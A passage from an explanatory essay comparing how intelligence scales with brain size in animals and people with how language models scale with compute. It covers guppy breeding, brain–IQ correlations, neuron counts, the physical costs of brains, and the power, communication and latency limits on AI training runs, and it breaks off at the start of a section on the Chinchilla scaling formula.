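The worry that all these tests are narrow is harder to dismiss. In one common test of self-control, an animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to go round to the open end instead of bumping into the side. According to *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, guppies did about as well as most mammals and birds, and only monkeys and apes clearly beat them. A fish with a 5-milligram brain is not as intelligent as most mammals, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence of general intelligence. The guppy experiments are therefore good evidence that larger brains can improve some kinds of learning, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

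### What the guppies paid

Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and they also died younger. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept 60 guppies in separate tanks with plenty of food. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, about 18 percent less than the 1,274 days for the small-brained fish. Large-brained fish also had a weaker innate immune response, the body's general defence against infection.

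That experiment kept the fish in a safe tank, where intelligence could rarely save their lives, so it measured a drawback of larger brains without the matching benefit. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that among predators, large-brained females had a survival advantage of 13.5 percent, while large-brained males had none. Whether a larger brain is a net benefit therefore depends on where the fish lives, even if its effect on learning is the same everywhere.

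### Brain size and IQ in people

Researchers compare people's brain size, measured from scans, with their scores on intelligence tests. They report the result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two measurements are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If *r* is 0.2, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher on the test.

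Early studies overestimated the link between brain size and intelligence. In 1991 the first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. Larger samples and unpublished results later lowered the estimate. A 2015 meta-analysis pooled many studies and found a correlation of 0.24. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) note in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* that the published correlations in that meta-analysis averaged 0.30 and the unpublished ones 0.17.

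*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) tested how much estimates like the 2015 figure depend on the analyst's choices. The team, which had also produced the 2015 figure, collected results from more than 26,000 people and analysed them in many defensible ways. The most extreme choices gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.37, but most reasonable ones gave one in the mid-0.20s.

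Nave and colleagues avoided the problem of unpublished results by announcing their analysis in advance and running it on a single large sample from the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. After adjusting for height, age, social circumstances and ancestry, any of which could make brain size and test scores rise together without one causing the other, they found a correlation of 0.19. But their intelligence test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and measurement error in such a short test lowers the correlation. Correcting for that error raised it to about 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports 0.28 for a larger UK Biobank sample.

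| Estimate | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First MRI study, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 |
| First meta-analysis of MRI studies and IQ, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Meta-analysis of 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| Nave and colleagues, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 |
| Deary and colleagues, 2021 | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 |

Brain size and IQ are correlated, but weakly. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.24 means brain size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. The other 94 percent comes from other factors, including errors in the tests.

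### Does the larger brain cause the higher score?

A breeder would need evidence that larger brains cause higher intelligence, because the two could be correlated for other reasons. If clever people tended to marry people with large heads, their children would inherit genes for both, and the traits would be correlated in the population even if brain size did nothing for intelligence.

Comparing siblings rules out this explanation. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherits genes for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to inherit unrelated genes for a higher IQ. Earlier studies of fewer than 100 people found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. The correlation within families was 0.18, after correction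 for measurement error, among 1,022 people with brain scans, and 0.19 among 2,698 people whose heads were measured with a tape.

Differences between siblings, such as a childhood illness, could still affect both brain size and test score. Lee and Morris (2025) use genetic data to argue against this explanation too. If a larger brain makes people more intelligent, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. A variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in another way, such as by improving the connections between neurons. One study had found 24 places in the genome with a clear effect on brain volume, and at all 24 the variant for a larger brain went with a higher IQ. Of 243 places with a clear effect on IQ, the variant for a higher IQ went with a larger brain at only 151 (62 percent), when chance alone would give about half.

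Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain size and intelligence is probably causal, but add that the pattern weakened when larger studies found more places in the genome that affect brain size. They favor the explanation that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions. If so, breeding for larger brains without adding those neurons would not raise intelligence.

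### From one standard deviation to a doubled brain

If brain size and IQ correlate at 0.2, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 0.2 × 15 = 3 IQ points above average. Nave and colleagues' results imply that one standard deviation is about 140 cubic centimetres, roughly a tenth of the average brain's volume.

An average human skull holds three American pints, or about 1,400 cubic centimetres, according to Scientific American's *Don't Brag about Your Large Brain, Pres. Trump*. Almost nobody has a skull that holds even four pints, so any estimate for a doubled brain extrapolates far outside the data. Doubling would add 10 SDs of brain size, which at 3 points per SD gives 30 points. However, Nave and colleagues found that the link between brain size and intelligence seemed to weaken or disappear among people with the very smallest and very largest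 brains.

The same line gives an absurd answer for chimpanzees. Their brains are about 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 7 SDs, smaller than ours, so the line predicts an IQ of 79, which is higher than about 8 percent of people score. Chimpanzee brains differ from ours in more than size, and the brains produced by a long breeding programme might too. The figure of 30 points for a doubled brain could therefore be much too high or much too low.

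### Selecting one trait to change another

The guppies' learning improved although nobody had selected them for it. Geneticists call this a correlated response, and a small extension of the breeder's equation predicts its size:

Gain in IQ per generation = *i* × *h*₁ × *G* × *h*₂ × 15

Here *i* is how many SDs above average the chosen parents are in brain size, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of brain size and IQ, respectively. *G* is the genetic correlation between the two traits, which measures how far the same inherited variants affect both. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci* estimates it at 0.24.

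The formula estimates how much selecting parents for larger brains changes their children's IQ. The parents' brains are large partly because of upbringing or chance, so their genes for brain size exceed the average by only *i* × *h*₁, measured in SDs of the genetic differences between people. Multiplying by *G* gives the part of this advantage that also affects IQ, and multiplying by *h*₂ × 15 converts it to IQ points.

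If brain size and IQ each have a heritability of 0.5 and the parents' brains are 2 SDs larger than average, the next generation's brains would be 1 SD larger and its average IQ would rise by 2 × 0.5 × 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points. Choosing parents 2 SDs above average in IQ instead would raise it by 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 points. Twin studies put both heritabilities nearer 0.8, which would increase both gains by the same proportion.

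Selecting for brain size would therefore take about four generations to match one generation of selecting for intelligence. By then the average brain would be about 40 percent larger, and the average person would have a bigger head than almost anyone alive today. The breeders would reach the limits on head size long before they had used much of the variation in intelligence. This seriously weakens the sceptics' example, which uses a poor proxy for intelligence and so makes breeding for intelligence look harder than it is.

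### Small differences in size, large differences in ability

These numbers also make the range of human intelligence hard to explain if brains and AI models follow similar scaling laws. By OpenAI's 2020 estimates, giving a language model 10 percent more connections reduces its error by less than 1 percent. Healthy human brains seldom differ from the average size by more than a third, so if intelligence depended on size in the same way, we should all be about equally clever. Yet people range from those who struggle with simple puzzles to those who make discoveries in mathematics.

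Part of the answer may be that we exaggerate the differences between people. IQ tests use questions that some people get right and others get wrong. They leave out the many things nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, and everything nobody can do. On a scale from a mouse to the best imaginable thinker, people might sit close together. Making slightly fewer errors may also make many more tasks solvable, since a proof fails if one step is wrong.

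Neither point explains why brain size accounts for so little of the variation that the tests do measure. The simplest explanation is that differences in scores come mainly from how well people's brains work rather than how big their brains are. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, which might make the signals between neurons noisier or the wiring less exact. The genetic results fit this explanation, because many of the variants that affect IQ have no matching effect on brain volume.

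If this is right, Hsu's favourable variants would mostly repair faults in brains of the present size. Once selection had removed those faults, further gains would need a larger brain or a better design. Nobody knows how intelligent a person without the faults would be, but the wide range of human ability would then be poor evidence about the effect of extra size, in brains or in machines.

### Neurons in humans, elephants and whales

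Brain size varies far more between species than between people, but differences between species are harder to interpret because some species' neurons are packed more tightly than others'. A monkey's brain has many more neurons than a rodent's brain of the same size, and a parrot's or songbird's brain has on average twice as many as a primate's brain of the same size. In many groups of animals, larger brains also have neurons packed less tightly, which helps explain why a cow is no smarter than a mouse.

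Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, helped develop a quick way to count neurons. Researchers grind the brain into an even soup of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, and count a small sample. The table combines counts from this method with estimates for chimpanzees and a Danish team's count from slices of pilot whale brain. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does much of the planning and reasoning. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is best known for fine control of movement.

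| | All neurons | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (estimates) | 28 billion | 6–7 billion | about 20 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37 billion | no count |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but almost 98 percent of them are in its cerebellum, perhaps because a trunk is so hard to control. Its cortex has about as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and a third as many as ours. Most people would rank the three species' intelligence in roughly the same order, so the number of cortical neurons seems a better proxy for intelligence than brain size.

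The pilot whale seems not to fit this pattern. If the count is right, it has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human without being obviously more intelligent. The count may be wrong, since Herculano-Houzel's formulas predict only a few billion for whales of this kind. Or the number of neurons may not determine intelligence by itself. Marhounová and colleagues list other things that affect how much information a brain can process, including the connections between neurons, the distances between them and how fast signals travel.

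### Did three lineages hit the same ceiling?

One argument in online debates about AI is that brains reach a natural limit at around 200 billion neurons, because elephants, whales and the ancestors of humans evolved large brains separately and all levelled off there. A blue whale's brain is about 0.007 percent of its body, and a newborn calf is already as big as a hippopotamus, so neither feeding a larger brain nor giving birth to a calf with one should have been an obstacle. If whales still did not evolve larger brains, extra neurons had presumably stopped being useful.

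The neuron counts do not support a shared ceiling. Humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 200 billion, and elephants have three times as many as we do. The ranking by cortical neurons is completely different, and the highest cortical count in the table is more than six times the lowest. Three lineages with total counts within a few-fold of one another could easily have stopped adding neurons for three different reasons.

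Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the larger brain leads to more surviving offspring. A whale has no hands and can't make fire or tools underwater, so it may gain little from being more intelligent. In that case, whales reached a limit on how much intelligence could help them, though more neurons might still have made them more intelligent. Another possible explanation is that signals take too long to cross a very large brain. We can't tell from the neuron counts which explanation is right, and only the signal delay would apply to machines in any obvious way.

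### What the growth of human brains shows

Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection would not have kept enlarging them for millions of years unless the benefits of each enlargement outweighed the extra energy it required. So larger brains kept bringing returns all the way from a chimpanzee's brain size to ours. Those returns may even have grown, if better brain organisation made each extra bit of tissue more useful.

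Fossils support the main premise. According to Scientific American, our ancestors' brains stayed about the size of a chimpanzee's for the first half of the seven million years since the two lineages separated, and then grew over the last three million. But the growth was not universal, since two small-brained relatives, *Homo floresiensis* in Indonesia and *Homo naledi* in South Africa, survived until quite recently.

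Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used similar evidence in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. He showed a graph of brain weight against body weight on logarithmic axes. Most mammals lie close to one straight line, while humans and their extinct relatives lie along a steeper one. He took the steeper line as an example of a different kind of scaling in biology, and as a precedent for AI researchers, who might also find something new to scale once pretraining ran out of data.

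The graph measures brain size, though, not what brains can do. It shows that our ancestors put more of their growth into the brain than other mammals did. To conclude that intelligence also rose, we need Yudkowsky's argument or the archaeological record of better tools.

Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, not intelligence itself. If people competed mainly with each other for mates and allies, even a very small advantage in intelligence could have led to more children. Brains could then have kept growing while each added gram contributed less and less intelligence. So the fossil record is good evidence against a hard limit below the human level, but it can't rule out diminishing returns.

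It is also unclear how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from brain size. A chimpanzee learns from its own experience and from the few animals around it, while a child who can talk also learns things that earlier generations took thousands of years to work out. If language and culture account for most of the difference, the tripling in brain size explains less than it appears to, and another tripling might bring people more skills without another leap of the same kind.

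Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to talk as we do, so a larger brain may have made language possible. An even larger one might make possible something we can't imagine, as a chimpanzee can't imagine grammar. But there may be no further step as important as language, which lets a species build up knowledge across generations. Brain size, language and culture developed together in a single lineage, so we can't determine from fossils how much each contributed.

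It is unclear why human brains stopped growing and began to shrink. Smaller bodies explain only part of the change. Scientific American lists several other guesses, for instance that brains became more efficient, or that people began to rely on one another's knowledge, so each person no longer had to know everything. Either would mean that the advantages of a large brain no longer outweighed its disadvantages, which depend on what the brain is made of and on the body that has to feed it.

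## The physical costs of size in brains and in computers

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body burns at rest. A larger brain would need even more energy and more wiring, its signals would have to travel further, and it would make childbirth harder. These side effects of size matter for AI only if they also occur in computers.

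### Energy and food

If a brain that uses 20% of the body's resting energy doubled in size, and each gram used as much energy as before, the body would burn 20% more energy at rest and the brain would use a third of the new total. For someone who burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, the increase would be 320 kilocalories, or about three bananas.

That is easy for people who live near a supermarket, but not for wild apes. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's article, reports that great apes' brains use about 9 percent of their calories, and that the apes already have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes plants easier to digest and gets more fat out of a carcass. They began using fire about 1.5 million years ago. Around that time, their brains grew from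 perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion, and later to 86 billion. The timing doesn't prove that cooking caused the growth, but if she is right, technology has already raised the energy limit on human brains once.

The energy burden is much heavier in infancy. The brain takes about 65 percent of the energy a newborn burns at rest, so doubling the brain would raise the baby's resting energy needs by about two-thirds, and the mother would have to supply the extra energy.

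### Wiring

Grey matter contains the bodies of the neurons and their local connections. White matter consists of axons, the long fibres that carry signals between distant regions. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared the volumes of the two in mammals from the pygmy shrew to the elephant. On logarithmic axes the species fell very close to a straight line with a slope of 1.23, according to a summary on a mathematical engineer's blog, *paper a day* (2006). In other words:

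white matter ∝ (grey matter)^1.23

White matter grows in proportion to grey matter raised to the power 1.23, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.35. About 40 percent of the human brain is white matter. If breeders doubled a brain from 100 parts, 60 grey and 40 white, to 200 parts, it would have about 113 parts of grey matter and 87 of white. The grey matter would grow by 88 percent instead of 100 percent.

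Zhang and Sejnowski explained the slope with geometry. They assumed that every patch of cortex sends out and receives the same thickness of long-range fibre, and that the brain's shape keeps those fibres as short as possible. The number of fibres then grows in proportion to the grey matter, and their length grows with the brain's width, which scales as the cube root of its volume. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. But larger animals have a thicker cortex, so their grey matter has less surface for its volume, which lowers the exponent by about 0.10.

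Later measurements give a similar or slightly lower exponent. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.16, based on scans of 201 brains. These exponents imply that brains could grow much larger before wiring's growing share made them "ultimately unsustainable", as Scientific American argues it would. Even at 1.23, each doubling of the grey matter raises the ratio of white to grey by only 17 percent, and white matter would fill 90 percent of the brain only after about 16 doublings. According to *Evolution of the human brain*, grey matter takes up about the same share of the whole brain in all monkeys and apes, including humans.

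The amount of wiring a brain needs also differs between groups of animals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) compared five rodents with ten primates and a tree shrew. Its scaling exponents imply that the same improvement requires very different amounts of wiring in the two groups.

| When the number of cortical neurons doubles | Rodents | Primates |
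|---|---|---|
| Volume of the whole cortex, with its white matter | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Volume of the white matter | 4.0 times | 2.1 times |

Rodents' neurons get bigger as their number rises, while primates' neurons hardly change in size. So how much a brain must grow to hold more neurons depends heavily on the design of those neurons. Primates also save space by sending a smaller fraction of their cortical neurons' axons through the white matter, but they lose some connections as a result.

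Poorer communication between regions may be the more serious cost of a large brain. Large brains group neurons with similar functions into tightly connected modules and have fewer direct links between modules. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, regards much of the specialisation in large brains as a way to cope with this shortage of links, not as a sign of greater intelligence. Consistent with this, Puxeddu and colleagues' scans showed that in larger brains, the distance between two regions had a stronger effect on how efficiently signals could pass between them. There is some evidence that this matters for thinking. In a small study of 29 healthy people, those whose brain regions communicated most directly had the best working memory.

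### Signal delay

Signals in a brain of twice the volume have about 26 percent further to travel. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but Balasubramanian points out that doubling its width doubles the energy it uses and makes signals only about 40 percent faster. Speed therefore rises with the square root of width. For signals to cross the larger brain in the same time, axons would have to be 1.26², or about 1.6, times as wide.

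That axon would be 1.26 times as long and have 2.5 times the cross-section, so it would take up 3.2 times as much space. The extra bulk would push the neurons further apart, so the axons would have to be longer and thicker still. In real brains, axons do get thicker in larger species, but not by enough to keep delays constant. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

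### Why each route to a smarter brain undercuts itself

Fox argues that physics limits intelligence because several changes that might make a brain smarter would each make something else worse.

| Change | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | More processing | More energy, more wiring and longer distances |
| More links between the two hemispheres | More direct communication | The thicker bundle of fibres pushes the hemispheres apart |
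| Thicker axons | Faster signals | Twice the energy for 40 percent more speed |
| Smaller, more tightly packed neurons | More neurons and shorter distances | Noisier signals |

The noise comes from ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane that produce its electrical pulses. They are so small that heat alone can flip them open or shut. In a neuron with many channels, these accidents average out and the signal is reliable, but a smaller neuron has room for fewer. Stiffer channels would flip by accident less often but use more energy. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire by accident more than 100 times a second.

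This is the only item in the table where Fox can show that brains are already close to a physical limit, and that limit is on how small the parts can be, not on how intelligent the whole can be. The other drawbacks show that a brain involves trade-offs, as any well-adjusted system does. If natural selection has settled on the best balance between thinking, food and safe births, any change will make something worse, however far the brain is from the most intelligent brain physics allows.

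### Birth

In the mid-20th century, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn gave the name "obstetrical dilemma" to the old idea that early birth was a compromise between the narrow pelvis favoured by walking upright and the wide birth canal needed for larger brains. Human babies are certainly born with unfinished brains. According to *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, a newborn has at most 30 percent of its adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 percent in great apes.

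*Genetic studies of gestational duration and preterm birth* outlines a 2012 proposal by Holly Dunsworth and colleagues that the mother's metabolism, not her pelvis, sets the time of birth. In their account, the fetus needs more and more energy until the mother can barely supply it, and the strain triggers labour through hormones. They noted that human pregnancy lasts longer than expected for a primate of our size, and that the baby and its brain are also larger than expected. A separate experiment weakened the case that the pelvis sets the limit. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* reports that Anna Warrener and colleagues found women's slightly wider hips did not make walking or running less efficient. If so, it is harder to explain why the birth canal stayed narrow.

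Defenders of the obstetrical dilemma accept that human pregnancy is not short, but reply that several pressures could have shaped its length, including the need for the baby's head to fit through the pelvis. The metabolic explanation also has a weakness. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out that mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy, so a woman about to give birth seems to have some capacity left. *Take it to the limit*, which criticises the metabolic explanation, still describes the question as open.

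Which side is right matters less for the breeders, because both limits apply to the brain at birth and most human brain growth happens afterwards. If newborns' brains stayed at their present size while adults' brains doubled, babies would be born with about 15 percent of their adult brain mass, and childhood would be longer and more helpless. Caesarean sections would allow babies with larger heads to be born, but would not help a mother who could no longer feed the fetus.

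### Why people have not already evolved larger brains

Some of these limits come from physics and others from the circumstances in which our ancestors lived. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a way to tell them apart, which they developed to judge proposals for enhancing humans with drugs or genetic changes. They ask of any supposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", and call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge." If nobody has a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

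- **Changed trade-offs.** The improvement used to cost more than it was worth, but conditions have changed. Food was once scarce and is now plentiful in rich countries.
- **Different values.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people may want something else.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection could not have produced the improvement at all, but people have tools and materials that can.

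Bostrom and Sandberg apply the challenge to brain growth. Slightly more growth in the womb or in infancy would once have raised the risk of starvation or of death in childbirth. Modern food supplies and obstetrics have reduced both risks, so the idea of increasing brain growth passes the challenge. The demands on people's brains have changed too. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, gives abstract thinking as an example. Our ancestors gained little from a talent for formal mathematics, but a modern person might happily give up some sense of smell to have it.

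Only some of the limits on brains depend on having a body. Those set by food and birth clearly do. So does the slowness of nerve signals, because no animal can grow copper wire or glass fibre, which carry signals at a large fraction of the speed of light. But a machine still needs energy to compute and to send signals, its parts still have to exchange information over a distance, and very small components are still noisy.

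The test works only where we know why a trait evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that sleep has functions besides saving energy that nobody fully understands, so a drug that reduced it could do hidden damage even if it seemed to require only some extra food. Similarly, since nobody knows why human brains have shrunk, large brains may have drawbacks biologists have not yet identified.

Noise is a problem for both brains and chips, but it can affect them differently. A 2011 Scientific American article gave the size of the newest transistors as 22 nanometres, and its updated version gives 14. Both versions warn that at around 10 nanometres, a single stray boron atom could make a transistor unpredictable. Chipmakers have kept improving transistors since then by changing their shape and materials. Neurons still use ion channels much like those of animals that lived hundreds of millions of years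 ago.

### Electric power

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform up to 2 × 10^15 simple operations (FLOP) a second. Including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, it draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the power used by about 65 million human brains. A data centre with that supply could run about 700,000 H100s. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

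In August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. It estimated that electric power would limit a run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, chip production to about 9 × 10^29, and latency to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32. Of these three limits, Epoch expected power to be reached first.

Companies rarely publish the compute used in their largest training runs, so any figure for 2026 is rough. The record probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives its recent growth as 4.2-fold a year. That suggests about 10^27 FLOP in 2026, within a factor of a few. This estimate is consistent with the plans of several companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to have single sites of about 1 GW running in 2026, enough for a few times 10^27 FLOP in three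 months.

Epoch's limit for 2030 is about 45 times what a 1 GW site full of H100s could do in three months. More efficient chips, longer runs and links between several sites would help close the gap. Power constrains both AI and brains, but in different ways. An animal's brain competes with its gut and muscles for a limited amount of food, whereas a company can buy more electricity as long as it can pay and someone can build the power stations and grid in time.

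### Communication between chips

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, a chip performs *n*³ multiplications, but it has to move only 3*n*² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. It therefore does *n*/3 multiplications for each number it moves. An H100 chip can do about 299 multiplications in the time it takes to move one 8-bit number to or from its main memory, so it can multiply at full speed only if *n* is at least about 900.

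Splitting a matrix multiplication across more chips gives each chip smaller matrices to multiply. Halving the width *n* of these square matrices cuts the multiplications to an eighth but the numbers to move only to a quarter, so each chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. Larger brains have a similar problem, because white matter, which carries signals between regions, takes up a larger share of their volume.

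Engineers can divide the work in several ways, and each has a price. If chips hold copies of the same model and read different text, they have to combine their proposed adjustments to every weight after each step. If they hold different slices of a layer, they have to exchange results several times per layer. They can also hold different layers and pass the text along like an assembly line, but then the later chips wait for the earlier ones. With *P* groups of chips and *m* portions of text, a simple assembly line is idle for this share of the time:

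(*P* − 1) / (*P* − 1 + *m*)

With four groups, the idle time is 43 percent for four portions and 9 percent for 32. But smaller portions mean smaller matrices, which bring back the first problem. Better schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they also need many portions.

A larger batch would ease all of this by giving each chip more to do at once. The batch is the amount of text the model processes between one adjustment of its weights and the next. It provides an estimate of which way to move the weights, and as with the sample in an opinion poll, enlarging it beyond a certain size hardly improves the estimate. In a common approximation, a batch of size *b* gives 1/(1 + *B*/*b*) of the greatest possible improvement per step, where *B* depends on the model. A batch of size *B* gives half of that improvement, and one nine times as large gives 90 percent.

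Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run. They counted a run as inefficient once its chips fell below 80 percent of the speed one chip can sustain alone. Their results for ordinary models, which use all their weights on every piece of text, depend greatly on the hardware.

| Equipment and method | Compute at which efficiency falls |
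|---|---|
| H100 chips with the standard network | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| The same, with the fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Fastest links and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Standard network, but batches that can grow much faster with scale | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The first row is only about 20 times the estimate for 2026, so companies would reach it in about two years at 4.2-fold growth a year. But the simulation assumed that fast links connect only eight chips at a time, and Nvidia has since sold racks that connect 72. The last row uses a more optimistic rule, reported by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, for how fast batches can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rule too optimistic to rely on.

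Beyond these thresholds a company can still train larger models, but it pays more for each unit of compute. Efficiency falls roughly with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of chips, so returns diminish mildly. With the cube root, eight times as many chips would each work at half speed, making the whole cluster four times as fast.

### The delay of each training step

Delay is different because extra chips eventually stop reducing it. During training, each adjustment of a model's weights has to finish before the next can start, and within each adjustment the data has to pass through every layer in order, forwards and then backwards. Adding chips can't make these operations happen at the same time.

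Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including the time to send the result on. About half of this is the shortest time they measured for a tiny multiplication on one chip. Their typical model has 100 layers with two multiplications each, and data passes through the layers in both directions, so each training step requires 400 multiplications in a row. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and at most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months.

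With 4 million pieces of text per step, the model could process about 9 × 10^15 pieces in total. At the usual ratio of 20 pieces per weight, it would have about 440 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so the largest possible training run would be about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the "latency wall".

The ceiling on compute is hard only for a given design and training time. It grows with the square of the training time, so a year-long run could use 16 times as much compute as a three-month run. It also grows with the square of any reduction in delay. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, much further than the length of a data centre, so most of the delay comes from the equipment and not from distance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction is about the most that anything like present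 technology could achieve, which would raise the ceiling a hundredfold. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise it.

The figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, because small errors in the assumptions about batches and layers change the result greatly. The simulation also ignores broken chips, which would be a constant problem in a cluster of millions. If batches could grow much faster than the number of layers, the limit set by delay would rise to about 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A run of that size would need more energy than the whole world uses in a year, so delay would no longer matter in practice.

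### Which of the costs carry over

Three of the four costs have a counterpart in computers. The distances in this table start from a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the rough estimate for 2026.

| Cost in brains | Counterpart in computers | Distance above a 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electric power, which companies can expand | About 200 times, by Epoch's estimate for 2030 |
| Wiring | Communication between chips, which lowers efficiency | About 20 times with 2024 equipment, and several hundred with the fastest links |
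| Signal delay | Minimum time for each training step | About 20,000 times for a three-month run |
| Birth | None, since a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy | No limit |

Cost would probably stop the growth of training runs before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, and at those prices a run at the latency wall would cost more than 20 trillion. Cheaper chips will lower these costs, but companies will still pay them only if the extra compute improves the model enough.

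## How prediction error falls as language models grow

Whether a larger training run is worth its price depends on how much it lowers the loss. Researchers estimate this in advance by training many smaller models on different amounts of text, recording the final loss of each, and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results.

### From the first curves to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model predicts, usually short words or parts of longer ones. As long as text and compute were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of weights, *N*:

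*L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Here, doubling *N* multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million weights or a billion. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made only a slight difference to the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use extra compute. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on fairly little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each learned from about 300 billion tokens.

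Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion weights. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text so that every run used the whole budget. Models that were too small could not make full use of the text, and models that were too large saw too little of it, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. The best size and the best amount of text grew at the same rate as the budget increased. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 3.2 times as large and was trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

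The team then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. Its training run used almost 200 times the compute of the largest fixed-budget experiment, so the advice held well outside the range of the experiments behind it. The usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight comes from Chinchilla.

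Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they used the same training schedule for runs of every length. Training normally adjusts the weights less and less as a run nears its end, so using one schedule made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later studies that traced much of the disagreement to other details, such as leaving some of the weights out of the count. It also finds Chinchilla's own advice robust.

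### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula, where *D* is the number of training tokens:

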